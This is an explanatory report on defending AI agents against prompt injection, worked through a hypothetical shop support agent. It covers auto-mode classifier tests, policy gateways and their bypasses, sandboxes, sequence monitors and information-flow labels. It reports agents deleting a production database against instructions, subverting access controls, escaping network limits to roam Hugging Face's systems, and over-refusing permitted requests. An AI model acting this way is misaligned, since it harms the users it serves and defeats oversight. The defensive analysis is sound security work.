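BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from an outside stress test of 128 scenarios, which varied in factors such as how many objects an action would affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions never went to the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the harmful actions among the 160 it did check. The scenarios were probably harder than everyday work, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, the difference between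 17% and 81% is a reason not to apply either figure to the shop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer test, in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one dangerous command. Auto mode was run on the same commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%, while the testers rejected 143, or 14%. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects. The testers also missed most of the commands that auto mode let through, catching six of 116, or about 5%.

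Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which attacked the classifier and suggested improvements. These reduced its miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so Anthropic hadn't simply tuned it to the examples it was given.

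Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar reviewer. Runs of the same scenario are correlated, so the 95% upper bound on the Claude models' failure rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 4%. The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. The attackers developed their attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the system they were attacking.

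### A judge for the shop's agent

Google's critic and Anthropic's classifier both compare an action with a trusted user's request. The shop's agent has no trusted user when it answers emails, because the person making the request may be the attacker. If a judge treated the stranger's email as the user's request, it would find that the user had asked the agent to send Ben's address. If the shop withheld the email, the judge would have only the shop's instructions and the ticket to go by. It could compare the customer number on the ticket with the one in the tool call, but a fixed rule does that without errors.

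A model used as a judge is more useful for the shop's fuzzy rules. No one can write an exact rule that lists everything "clean up old branches" permits a coding agent to delete, or that defines what makes a complaint about a kettle credible. A model can detect that the same photograph of a cracked kettle also came with a complaint about a toaster, or that a reply mentions somebody's dialysis. It will sometimes be wrong, but without it there would often be no check at all.

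Detectors also need little computing power. Lasso Security claims that its guardrail makes each decision in under five milliseconds on ordinary processors, according to Agent Security Index. Many attackers reuse attacks that have worked elsewhere, and a fast detector can stop many of these before they reach the agent or a member of staff, as WAFs do for websites. David C accepts techniques that make injection harder but wants designs to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model. Researchers have tested this approach by running detectors alongside fixed rules.

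The shop could sensibly use the detector to reduce the agent's access instead of deleting emails. An email with a high score could go to a copy of the agent that can explain the returns policy but can't open any records. With 1,000 emails a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten honest customers each day would wait for a person to look up their orders. An attack that the detector missed would reach the ordinary agent, but that agent's login opens only the record on the ticket.

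## Enforcing rules on tool calls, processes and networks

A login that opens only one customer's record protects Ben however the stranger words the email, because the database checks the login, not the email. Computer security specialists have called this kind of safeguard a reference monitor since the 1970s. It is a check that every request must pass through, that the requester can't alter, and that is small enough for people to verify.

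The most familiar examples are in operating systems. To open a file on Linux, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Baracaldo describes how Linux's security framework places hooks, which are calls to a security module, at critical points in the kernel. The module allows or refuses each request, and ordinary programs cannot edit it. The whole Linux kernel is too large to verify, but seL4, the kernel in Alhindi's experiments, is small enough to verify with a mathematical proof.

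An instruction in an agent's prompt has none of these properties. The model may fail to follow it on some calls, other text in the prompt can override it, and nobody can verify a model with billions of parameters.

### Why the check belongs at the tool call

An attacker can reword an email endlessly, but the model can act on it only by writing a tool call. A short program can check that call because it contains only a function name and a few arguments.

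AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also recommends enforcing rules at the tool call, because a model can act only through its tools. Google Cloud's *Best practices* describes a policy check at the same point. A user and an agent can discuss a marketing campaign freely, and the check runs only when the agent tries to launch it.

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that MCP covers how an agent finds and calls tools but has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs. Companies have to add that step themselves, usually with a gateway or extra code in the agent's own program.

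### Amazon's gateway

Amazon sells a gateway of this kind as part of AgentCore, its service for hosting agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced on 3 March that the policy feature was available in thirteen regions. Every tool call sent through the gateway includes the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments. The gateway checks these against the company's policies, then passes the call to the tool or refuses it. It also logs each decision, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

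Companies can write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation rules. AWS also offers to draft them from plain English. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing about earlier requests, so an evaluation always finishes and the same request always gets the same answer. These restrictions also make the policies easier to verify than a general-purpose program.

In a request, the user's identity comes from a token and the arguments come from the model. The token is a signed record that the user receives when signing in, and it can contain claims about the user, such as a customer tier. The model can't alter a claim without invalidating the signature. In one of AWS's examples, Platinum customers who order at least 50 items can get a bulk discount. The gateway reads the tier from the token and the quantity from the tool call. A customer who convinces the agent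 that she is a Platinum member still won't get the discount, because her token lists a different tier.

Once a company attaches a set of policies to the gateway, the gateway refuses every call that no policy permits. A policy can also forbid a call, and a forbid always overrides a permit, whatever the order of the policies. Mistakes in the policies are therefore more likely to block honest customers than to let attackers through, although a permit that is too broad still lets them through.

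When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the current policies would refuse whatever the arguments were. GitLab hides tools in a similar way, according to its *Agent tool governance*. The protection comes from the gateway refusing the call. AWS says the model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, but a model can guess a tool's name or read it in an attacker's email. Hiding tools mostly keeps the agent from making plans that depend on tools it can't use.

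### A refund policy for the shop

Suppose the shop wants to pay only refunds under $500, and none more than 90 days after the order. It could write two policies in Cedar, closely modelled on an example from AWS:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.dollars < 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayRefund",
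  resource
)
when {
  context.input.purchased.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

The first policy lets any signed-in user's agent pay a refund if the amount is below 500. The second adds 90 days to the purchase date and forbids the refund if the result is in the past. Four requests show how they combine:

| Refund the agent requests | Permit | Forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
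| $60 for Ann's cracked kettle, ordered 10 days ago | Applies | Doesn't apply | Allowed |
| $5,000 for an order from 10 days ago | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Refused by default |
| $60 for a toaster ordered 120 days ago | Applies | Applies | Refused |
| $80 for a toaster that works perfectly, ordered 10 days ago | Applies | Doesn't apply | Allowed |

The gateway refuses the $5,000 refund whether the cause is a planted instruction, a persuasive customer or a misplaced decimal point. It allows the undeserved $80 refund because the request looks the same as Ann's.

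The 90-day rule has a weakness that the $500 rule doesn't. The model fills in both the amount and the purchase date as arguments. A false amount doesn't help an attacker, because the payment service pays whatever amount is in the call. But if an email persuades the agent to enter last week's date for a year-old order, the forbid rule doesn't apply and the shop pays. AWS's own version of the policy also takes the order date from the arguments. The shop can fix this by having the refund function look up the date in the order database, but then part of the policy is in the function's code. AWS warns that such checks become hard to audit when a company scatters them across many tools.

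The rule that compares customer numbers could be a third policy, which would take the trusted number from the token. This is easy when customers sign in to a chat window, because signing in provides a token for each customer. For emails, the ticket system would have to identify the writer and obtain a token for that customer. If the agent uses its own token for every ticket, the gateway can't distinguish Ann's request from the stranger's.

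Because Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, these policies can't cap the total of several refunds. AWS has since added a second policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on earlier calls in a session.

### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presented an open-source alternative in April 2026. The toolkit checks each action against rules before the action runs. Companies can write the rules in Cedar, Rego (another policy language) or YAML, a plain format for settings. Microsoft compares the toolkit to an operating system's kernel and says each check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

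The comparison with a kernel is only partly accurate. According to Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, the toolkit runs as middleware in the same process as the agent, without a separate gateway. This makes it fast and easy to install. But a program can usually modify other code in its own process, so an agent with a tool that runs code there might be able to modify the toolkit. An agent that only looks up orders and pays refunds has no means of doing so. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that the toolkit is not a substitute for operating-system isolation and recommends running it with containers and network policies.

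The toolkit's defaults are also less strict than those of Amazon's gateway. If a developer installs the toolkit without loading any policies, it allows every action, and the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. Microsoft credits outside testers at Periculo with identifying this risk and recommends a strict mode that refuses anything without an explicit permission. The toolkit does refuse an action if evaluating a policy causes an error.

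Companies can also choose how the toolkit resolves conflicts between rules. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists four options. Under one, any refusal overrides every permission, as in Cedar. Under another, any permission overrides every refusal, so the shop's two refund rules would allow the $60 refund on the 120-day-old toaster. An auditor who reads the rules without checking which option the company chose could misjudge what they allow.

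*Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment of Microsoft's toolkit by the consultancy Rubinlake, reports that independent testers examined the code and published 15 ways to bypass the checks, while calling the architecture sound in theory. Rubinlake found no documented production deployments and advised companies to try the toolkit on one non-critical agent first. Microsoft still labels it a preview, and later versions may have closed some of the gaps.

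### A perfect score on its own test

The best-known evidence for the toolkit compares it with written safety instructions. Microsoft reports that, in an internal test with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, instructions alone led to violations in 26.67% of adversarial cases. The toolkit's documentation puts the toolkit's violation rate at 0.00%, according to maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*. PolicyLayer, which sells deterministic policies, says in *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* that the result "should end the argument" over whether such policies are worth the engineering effort.

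The test's design doesn't support that conclusion. *Benchmark*, the project's description of the test, sorts the adversarial prompts into three groups of 15: destructive commands, attempts to override the agent's instructions, and false claims of authority. The rules limit the agent to read-only database queries and to file access within one folder. They blocked every action they prohibit, which is what the study was designed to show.

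The same results appear in the description of *Agent Control Plane*, an earlier package from the code repository of Imran Siddique, whom Microsoft names as the toolkit's creator. The rules and the test prompts therefore come from the same project. A developer who chooses both the rules and the test attacks can get a score of 0% from any rule that works as written. Such a test is useful for catching programming errors, but it doesn't show how much harm the rules would prevent at a company where attackers choose their own targets. For example, a query that reads every customer's address would pass these rules because it only reads data.

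The project also reports no false alarms, but all 15 valid prompts were requests to read or analyse something. In the shop, a read-only rule would block every refund, including Ann's.

The 26.67% is weaker still. It represents 12 misses in 45 adversarial prompts, and *Benchmark* says that the agent with written instructions "simulates an LLM". Its average response time was 0.02 milliseconds, the same as the rule engine's, while a real language model takes thousands of times longer. The "model" was therefore probably a short program that imitated one, in which case its failure rate reflects the programmer's assumptions. It is described as catching about 80% of the direct commands and 30% of the override attempts, which would mean 13 or 14 misses in those two groups alone, more than the 12 in the results. Microsoft may have repeated the test with a real model before publishing the figure, but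 it would be unlikely to get exactly 12 misses again.

A later Microsoft test gives better evidence. *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for a bank's support desk. The requirement was that anyone who wants to read or change the data of a sensitive customer, such as a VIP, must have verified authorisation. Microsoft used its ASSERT tool to generate test conversations from this requirement instead of from the rule that enforced it.

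The tests showed that the agent already had a correct, deterministic check, but only for deposit accounts. The services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and did not call it. Microsoft then ran the same 72 prompts against three versions of the agent. The original broke the requirement in 8% of cases, a version with a more defensive prompt in 6%, and a version with one fixed rule for all services in 0%. If these are percentages of all 72 prompts, the defensive prompt prevented only one or two violations. None of the versions mishandled permitted requests in this test.

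These made-up cases show how a correct check can fail because some requests never reach it, though Microsoft says they don't indicate how often such failures happen in real deployments. The new rule covers any service that reports a customer's risk tier. But the published excerpt treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", so a new service that left out the field would reopen the gap.

### A coding agent told to change nothing

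The coding agent in Baracaldo's main example was told to change nothing, but it had write access to the production database and deleted it. If the agent had used a read-only login, the database would have returned an error.

The two safeguards work quite differently:

| | "Don't change anything" in the prompt | A read-only database login |
|---|---|---|
| What applies it | The model, if it takes the instruction into account | The database, on every command |
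| What can defeat it | A model error, an unexpected result or planted text | A flaw in the database, or another login with more access |
| What happens to a delete command | The database runs it | The database refuses it |
| What it can express | Almost anything | Which account may do what to which data |

A coding agent usually has to change something to be useful. A company can let it change a copy of the database and give it read-only access to the production database. When the agent's job is to alter the production database, read-only access won't work, and the company has to rely on narrower permissions, a person's approval and backups.

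The agent also mustn't be able to find a login with more access than its own. If an administrator's password is in a settings file on the same machine, an agent that gets a "permission denied" error can read the file and connect as the administrator. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, agents that ran into ordinary errors sometimes subverted access controls without an attacker. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, therefore limits credentials separately from code and tools. Microsoft admits that its toolkit doesn't track which credentials an agent is holding or revoke them when the agent moves to a new task, so an agent that received an email token for one task may still have it during the next.

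### Sandboxes and network limits

Rules on tool calls work poorly when the tool runs any command the agent writes, because many different commands can delete the same file. A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting the process that runs the command. If the process has no access to a folder, the operating system blocks any attempt to open it, whichever program the command uses.

Security teams used sandboxes long before AI agents existed, and sandboxes need little adaptation for them. Prediction Guard's *Governing AI agents that execute code* recommends running such agents without administrator rights, with access only to listed folders and with software packages only from an approved source. Prediction Guard, which sells controls for agents, also advises against ordinary containers, because they share one kernel and a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container. Alternatives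 include a microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and gVisor, which puts a second kernel-like layer between the program and the real kernel.

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent that needs to edit a project's files can also ruin them, so the company still needs backups that the agent can't reach.

Network limits carry over in much the same way. Prediction Guard recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses, which for the shop could be the gateway and the model provider. This also makes the gateway more like a reference monitor, because the agent can no longer contact the payment service directly.

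A firewall can't replace the gateway, though. Chuvakin (2026) explains in *Firewalling the AI Era* that two connections between the same systems can use the same addresses and port even though one reads a code repository and the other rewrites it. A firewall also can't detect actions that never cross the network, or work out an agent's task from encrypted traffic alone. Whether the shop's agent emails Ann or the stranger, the firewall may detect only a connection to the same mail service. Attackers can also exploit approved addresses. If a coding agent is allowed to upload to a public code-hosting site, it can send company data to an attacker's account there.

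Chuvakin, writing on the blog of Cisco, which sells firewalls, argues that firewalls should use more information about agents, their tools and their owners. He also points out that investigators can use existing firewall records to check which systems an agent contacted, because those records are independent of the logs the agent writes itself.

### Requests that avoid the gateway and tools that do too much

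AWS says its policies apply to all tool traffic that goes through the gateway. They don't apply to a function inside the agent's own program, or to an agent that connects straight to the database with a stored password. PolicyLayer says a typical company uses several kinds of agents, including coding assistants, a supplier's customer-service product and programs its own staff have written. Each agent has separate controls or none, and the controls don't take account of each other's decisions. PolicyLayer wants companies to put a single gateway, the product it sells, in front of all their MCP servers, but tools that don't use MCP would still need another check.

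The more reliable remedy is to make the tools reject direct requests. If only the gateway has the credentials for the payment service, an agent that bypasses the gateway can't pay anyone. This works even for agents the security team doesn't know about, as long as nobody has given them credentials of their own.

A different problem arises when the call goes through the gateway but the tool is too general. In Microsoft's guide for .NET, an agent has a tool called `database_query`, which accepts a query as text. The example query retrieves every customer's full record. The guide's sample policy refuses calls by default and allows or blocks tools by name. If the shop allowed this tool so that the agent could find Ann's order, the agent could also read every other customer's record.

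The shop could write a rule that inspects the query, but the rule would have the same weakness as a WAF, because an attacker can write one query in many ways. The shop would do better to replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as a function that takes an order number and returns only that order. The gateway can then check a single number. The login limited to the record on the ticket would also work, whatever the query contains.

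Narrow tools make an agent less flexible. A support agent can manage with perhaps a dozen functions, but an analyst's agent that has to answer new questions about sales every day probably needs to write its own queries. The company could first remove names and addresses from the data, so that even a badly chosen query can't reveal them.

### Harm that every rule allows

None of these measures stops the $80 refund for the working toaster. Siddique's retail demonstration of the Microsoft toolkit lists "refund fraud prevention" among its features, but fixed rules can prevent only fraud that shows up in the data they check.

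Refunds are only one kind of permitted misuse. The shop's agent could also email Ann that her warranty has expired when it hasn't. The rules allow the email, and no field in the call records whether its contents are true. Microsoft's list of limitations includes several similar cases. The toolkit doesn't detect whether the content passed to an allowed tool is a hallucination. It can approve a warehouse robot's move to a location where a person is standing. If an agent may both read a database and post to Slack, it can post the customer list in a public channel.

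In the Slack example, the harm comes from combining two actions, so a rule that tracks earlier calls could block the second. Such a rule wouldn't help in the toaster example, because no record of earlier calls would show whether the toaster works.

Sometimes only the wording of a request suggests that something is wrong. In a second test of the bank agent, Microsoft used 120 new cases that included attempts to pressure the agent with unverified claims of authority. No field separated these from legitimate requests, so Microsoft compared a trained classifier with a stricter prompt. Both prevented all the violations in the test. But with the stricter prompt, the agent mishandled 47% of the permitted behaviour, for example by refusing legitimate requests. The rate was 27% with the classifier, the same as with neither measure, though that is still high for a bank.

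The shop could also obtain the missing fact by asking customers to return faulty goods, having staff inspect them, and recording the result in the order system. The refund function could then refuse any order without a "confirmed faulty" mark, which the agent can't set. This would replace a judgement about whether a complaint is credible with a strict rule, but it would require a return parcel and a few minutes of staff time, and Ann would wait a week for her $60.

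Asking a person to approve each refund is quicker but gives that person less information. GitLab's approval prompt shows the name of the tool and a description of the action. A similar prompt in the shop might read "Refund $80 on order 2417", which doesn't help the reviewer judge the toaster. The prompt would have to include the customer's photographs and earlier claims, and even then the reviewer could be wrong. For purchases this small, the shop may reasonably decide that paying an occasional false claim costs less than inspecting every toaster.

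## Rules that follow sequences of actions and flows of data

A check that examines one tool call at a time can't stop an agent from reading the customer list from a database and then posting it to Slack. To prevent this, a check has to keep a record of the agent's earlier actions and, ideally, also determine which data went into the agent's next call.

### What a monitor can decide from one run

Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such checks in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a policy. Because these monitors can use only the steps taken so far, they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite step and nothing the program does later can correct it.

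One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send anything after it has read a file. A machine with two states can enforce this rule. The machine permits everything in the first state and moves to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send something, the machine stops it.

Some policies about information, however, depend on comparing more than one possible run. Suppose the stranger's email persuades the shop's agent to answer "We are looking into it" if Ben has an order on the way and "Thank you for writing" if he doesn't. Either reply tells the stranger whether Ben has an order on the way, even though the shop might send either sentence to anybody. The leak is the difference between the run in which Ben has an order and the run in which he doesn't, and the monitor observes only one of them.

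A monitor can still prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check, such as "send no reply after opening a customer's record", but that rule would also block Ann's confirmation. Much recent research on agents is aimed at finding stricter rules that a monitor can check and that still let the agent do its job.

### Cisco's Project Quarry

Cisco released Project Quarry in October 2026. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across a sequence of individually harmless actions. It follows older detection tools such as Snort, which matches rules against network traffic, and YARA, which does the same for malicious files. Analysts write rules for these tools in a common language and can share them. According to Goodtech's *Cisco Quarry*, Quarry applies the idea to an agent's whole session,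 including messages, tool calls, command results and MCP traffic.

Goodtech gives the example of an agent that reads a file of credentials and then contacts an outside server. A company may permit each action, but Quarry raises an alert if the agent contacts the server within four steps of reading the file. Quarry compiles each rule into a finite-state machine, similar to Schneider's two-state machine but larger, and rejects faulty rules before it processes any session.

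Because of the four-step limit, the machine has to count. One way to build it uses six states: a start state, four states that count down the remaining steps, and an alert. Reading a secret sets the count to four. Each later step that isn't an outside request lowers the count by one, and when the count runs out the machine returns to the start. Suppose the shop also has a coding agent that maintains its refund software. Here are two of its sessions:

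| Step | Harmful session | Legitimate session | State afterwards, in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a bug report with a planted instruction | Reads the refund function | Start |
| 2 | Opens the settings file with the payment key | Opens the settings file with the payment key | 4 steps left |
| 3 | Writes a short script | Corrects the function | 3 steps left |
| 4 | Runs the script, which contacts the attacker's server | Sends a test refund to the payment service | Alert |

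The machine goes through the same states in both sessions, so it raises a false alert on the legitimate one. The shop could add the payment service to a list of approved destinations, and the rule would then ignore step 4 of that session. This exception would help an attacker little, because stolen keys sent to the payment service would be hard to collect.

A person can often settle such a case quickly. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*, explains that Quarry returns the operations and fragments that triggered a rule, so the reviewer would find the destination in the alert. Other components handle warning someone, blocking the action or quarantining it. This division seems sensible for a rule that can't distinguish the two sessions in the table.

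### How long to remember

An attacker can defeat the four-step rule by having the agent do five harmless things between reading the key and sending it. A longer window makes this harder, and Superagent's *creating rules* gives an almost identical rule with a 30-event window. But a longer window also flags more legitimate work. If a coding agent contacts an outside server in 5% of its steps, regardless of what it has just read, a harmless read of a secret leads to a false alarm about 19% of the time with a four-step window (1 − 0.95^4) and about 79% of the time with a 30-step window. Schneider's machine permanently blocks sending after the read, so waiting doesn't help the attacker, but the program can't send anything legitimate either.

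Cloudflare's *custom rules* describes rules that match valid or invalid orders of requests to a web service. The rules work only when a session identifier links the requests to one user, and they keep a session's sequence for at most ten minutes.

Agents can keep acting for days. In July 2026, according to Antipov, AI agents in a test got around limits on their internet access, found exposed credentials and spent about two and a half days inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Specialists later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which looked ordinary. Cisco has used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have detected the intrusion, but it hasn't run Quarry on the real logs. Detection points are much easier to identify once the whole timeline is known, and Cisco's exercise doesn't show how many false alarms the same rules would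 have raised on other days.

These rules also depend on the quality of the logs. According to Superagent's *rule language*, some events record only what an agent asked to do, not what it did, and some integrations log only the request or only the result. A rule could therefore raise an alert about a transfer that a firewall had already refused, or miss a read that was never logged.

Even with perfect logs, Quarry can recognise only the sequences that someone has described. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (2026) instead builds a finite-state machine from logs of harmless sessions and permits only the orders of tool calls, and the ranges of arguments, that the machine contains. An attack that nobody foresaw would then usually fail, but so would a legitimate request that never came up in the logs. This could suit an agent that processes invoices the same way every day, but it would probably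 suit a support agent less well, because support agents often get unusual requests.

### Rules that depend on a classifier

Quarry's rules can also use trained classifiers and language models, for instance to judge whether a document contains a suspicious instruction. The finite-state machine still gives the same result for the same inputs, but one of those inputs is now a classifier's or model's judgment, which may be wrong.

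The shop could write a rule that raises an alert when a classifier flags an email as an injection and the agent then opens another customer's record. If the classifier misses 10% of attacks, the rule will miss at least those 10%, but it will raise far fewer false alarms than the classifier alone. For example, if the classifier raises ten false alarms a day and one ticket in 50 involves a second customer, like the daughter's question about her father's order, the rule would raise about one false alarm every five days. This assumes that the classifier is equally likely to wrongly flag tickets with and without a second customer.

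A rule that raises an alert when *either* condition holds catches attacks that the classifier misses, but it also produces the false alarms of both conditions.

### Influence instead of order

A rule about the order of actions can also go wrong when several actions happen at once. If one of the shop's agents opens Ben's record while another is writing to Ann, the log contains a lookup followed by an email, although the email has nothing to do with Ben. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that avoids this error by recording which events could have influenced which others.

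FORGE keeps these records as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point, and an arrow leads from an event to any later event that may depend on it. When a model writes something, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the prompt, because it can't determine which of them the model used. Before an action runs, FORGE traces the arrows backwards to find everything that may have influenced it.

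Companies write the rules in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. The paper's main example is a rule that blocks any message to an outside recipient if untrusted text influenced the message and it may contain sensitive data. In the shop, this rule would block the reply to the stranger, which depends on the stranger's email and Ben's record. It would also block the confirmation to Ann, which depends on her email and her record.

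The shop needs a rule that takes account of whose record it is. In simplified Datalog, it could look like this:

```
Holds(e, c) :- RecordOf(e, c).
Holds(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, d), Holds(d, c).

Deny(a) :- Reply(a), TicketCustomer(a, t),
           Holds(a, c), c != t.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event holds a customer's data if it returned that customer's record or depends on another event that holds the data. The second line refers to itself, so it follows the data through any number of steps. The last rule denies a reply that holds the data of anyone other than the customer on the ticket. As in Cedar, a denial overrides any permission.

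This rule stops the stranger and lets Ann's confirmation through. It also stops "We are looking into it", the coded reply about whether Ben has an order on the way. DLP software would let that reply through because it contains none of Ben's data, but the graph has a path from Ben's record to the reply.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be, though. If the agent answers Ben's own complaint and then Ann's in the same session, Ben's record is still in the prompt when the agent writes to Ann, and FORGE denies the reply. To avoid this, the shop would have to start a new session for each ticket and keep the agent's memory from carrying data between them.

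Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts in the graph are correct. A missing arrow in the graph can hide a leak, while an unnecessary one only causes extra blocking. FORGE doesn't cover raw network connections opened by an agent's program, because they bypass the functions FORGE monitors.

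### What FORGE does to an agent's work

When FORGE blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason, so the agent can try another way to complete the task. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of customer-service tasks with simulated users. With FORGE, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The gains are partly due to the set-up, since the researchers derived FORGE's rules from the same policies the agents had to follow. An organization whose rules fit its cases less closely should expect smaller gains, or none.

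Rules can also require certain steps before they allow an action. In one test, a team of agents consulted a US government database of drug labels, and each agent needed a supervisor's approval from the current session. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They still answered every question correctly with FORGE, although the trials took somewhat longer. Another set of rules stopped a coding agent from publishing its changes until a code scanner and a secret scanner had checked every recent edit. A company could require a scan by its existing SAST tool in the same way.

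### Labels in FIDES and CaMeL

An information-flow label records where data came from or who may read it, and software keeps the label attached as it uses the data. Military computer systems have used such labels since the 1970s. In the Bell–LaPadula model, a user with "secret" clearance can't read top-secret files or write to anyone with a lower clearance.

Two systems from 2025 apply labels to agents: FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. Both record whether data is trustworthy and who may receive it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy piece, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. For the shop, the labels could look like this:

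| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email | No | Staff, the stranger |
| Ben's order history | Yes | Staff, Ben |
| A reply based on both | No | Staff |
| Ann's email | No | Staff, Ann |
| Ann's order history | Yes | Staff, Ann |
| A reply based on both | No | Staff, Ann |

The stranger may not receive the first reply, so a check on the recipient stops it. Ann may receive the second.

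Another FIDES rule forbids consequential actions while the agent's context contains untrusted text. This stops the stranger from triggering a refund, but it also stops Ann. FIDES therefore gives the main model only a placeholder for the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and answers a narrow question about it, such as whether the goods arrived "damaged", "late" or neither. The shop's policy could accept such an answer as grounds for a refund, because one word from a fixed list cannot contain an instruction.

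CaMeL separates the two jobs more strictly. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which the planning model never reads untrusted content. One model writes a short program from the trusted request, and only then does an interpreter run it, checking the labels at each tool call. The shop's program might be:

```
ticket  = current_ticket()
order   = latest_order(ticket.customer)
problem = ask_second_model(ticket.email,
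                           "damaged, late or other?")
if problem == "damaged":
    pay_refund(order)
send_reply(ticket.customer, problem)
```

The stranger's instruction reaches only the second model, which can return only "damaged", "late" or "other". No line of the program opens Ben's record, and the email can't add one. If the planning model had written a program that takes the customer number from the email, the stranger could have supplied Ben's number. The interpreter would then have blocked the reply because it would have sent Ben's data to someone not allowed to read it.

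CaMeL doesn't prevent a refund for an undamaged kettle. A fixed program also handles unexpected requests poorly. If Ann asks the shop to send a replacement to her sister, the program files her email under "other" and a staff member has to deal with it.

### When labels spread

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their system, CaMeL, solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi also used, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss of seven percentage points is modest, given that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

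Palumbo and colleagues' 2026 results on AgentDojo show a much larger trade-off. They used FORGE to enforce two policies on the same agent. One was the label policy from FIDES. The other, which they call a provenance policy, checks each action separately, including whether the user asked for its effect and whether its recipient came from an acceptable source. They tested each configuration on 97 ordinary tasks and in 949 runs with an attack, and repeated the full set five times. The agent in the table also repeated the user's request to itself after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with AgentDojo.

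| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the label policy also kept the agent from completing more than half of its ordinary tasks. Once the agent had read one untrusted web page or email, the label applied to everything it did next, and the monitor blocked any consequential action. The provenance policy allowed such an action if the user had asked for it. That policy would be harder to apply at a support desk, where the agent has no trusted user.

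The 33.2% probably understates what FIDES can do. The test used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without the placeholders that let FIDES keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. The standard agent also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the CaMeL results came from a different set-up, so the figures can't be used to rank the designs.

In the simplest of the added defences, a model picks the tools a task needs. This defence let through more ordinary tasks than either policy, but also about three times as many attacks as the provenance policy. A company whose agent only arranges meetings might reasonably prefer it. It would do little to protect the shop, because the attack there uses the same two tools as Ann's refund.

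AgentDojo recorded a few attacks as successful even under the two policies, partly because it sometimes counts an attempted tool call as a success. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded the attempts that FORGE had blocked, 0.3% of attacks succeeded under the label policy and 0.2% under the provenance policy. These remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

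Better estimates of which data a model used, such as those from Xu and colleagues' Sightline, could slow the spread of labels. But Sightline misses some real flows. If a company used it to remove labels, Ben's data would occasionally lose its label by mistake, and the check on the recipient would let the data through. The agent would do more useful work, but the company would no longer have a guarantee.

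### What a proof of security covers

Benchmarks can't show that *no* attack will work, so some researchers try to prove it. They first need a definition of security. A system satisfies the classical definition, noninterference, if any two runs that differ only in the secrets look the same to the attacker. Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that this is too strict for a useful agent. An assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free hours violates noninterference because its answers depend on the owner's calendar, even though the owner wants it to share those hours.

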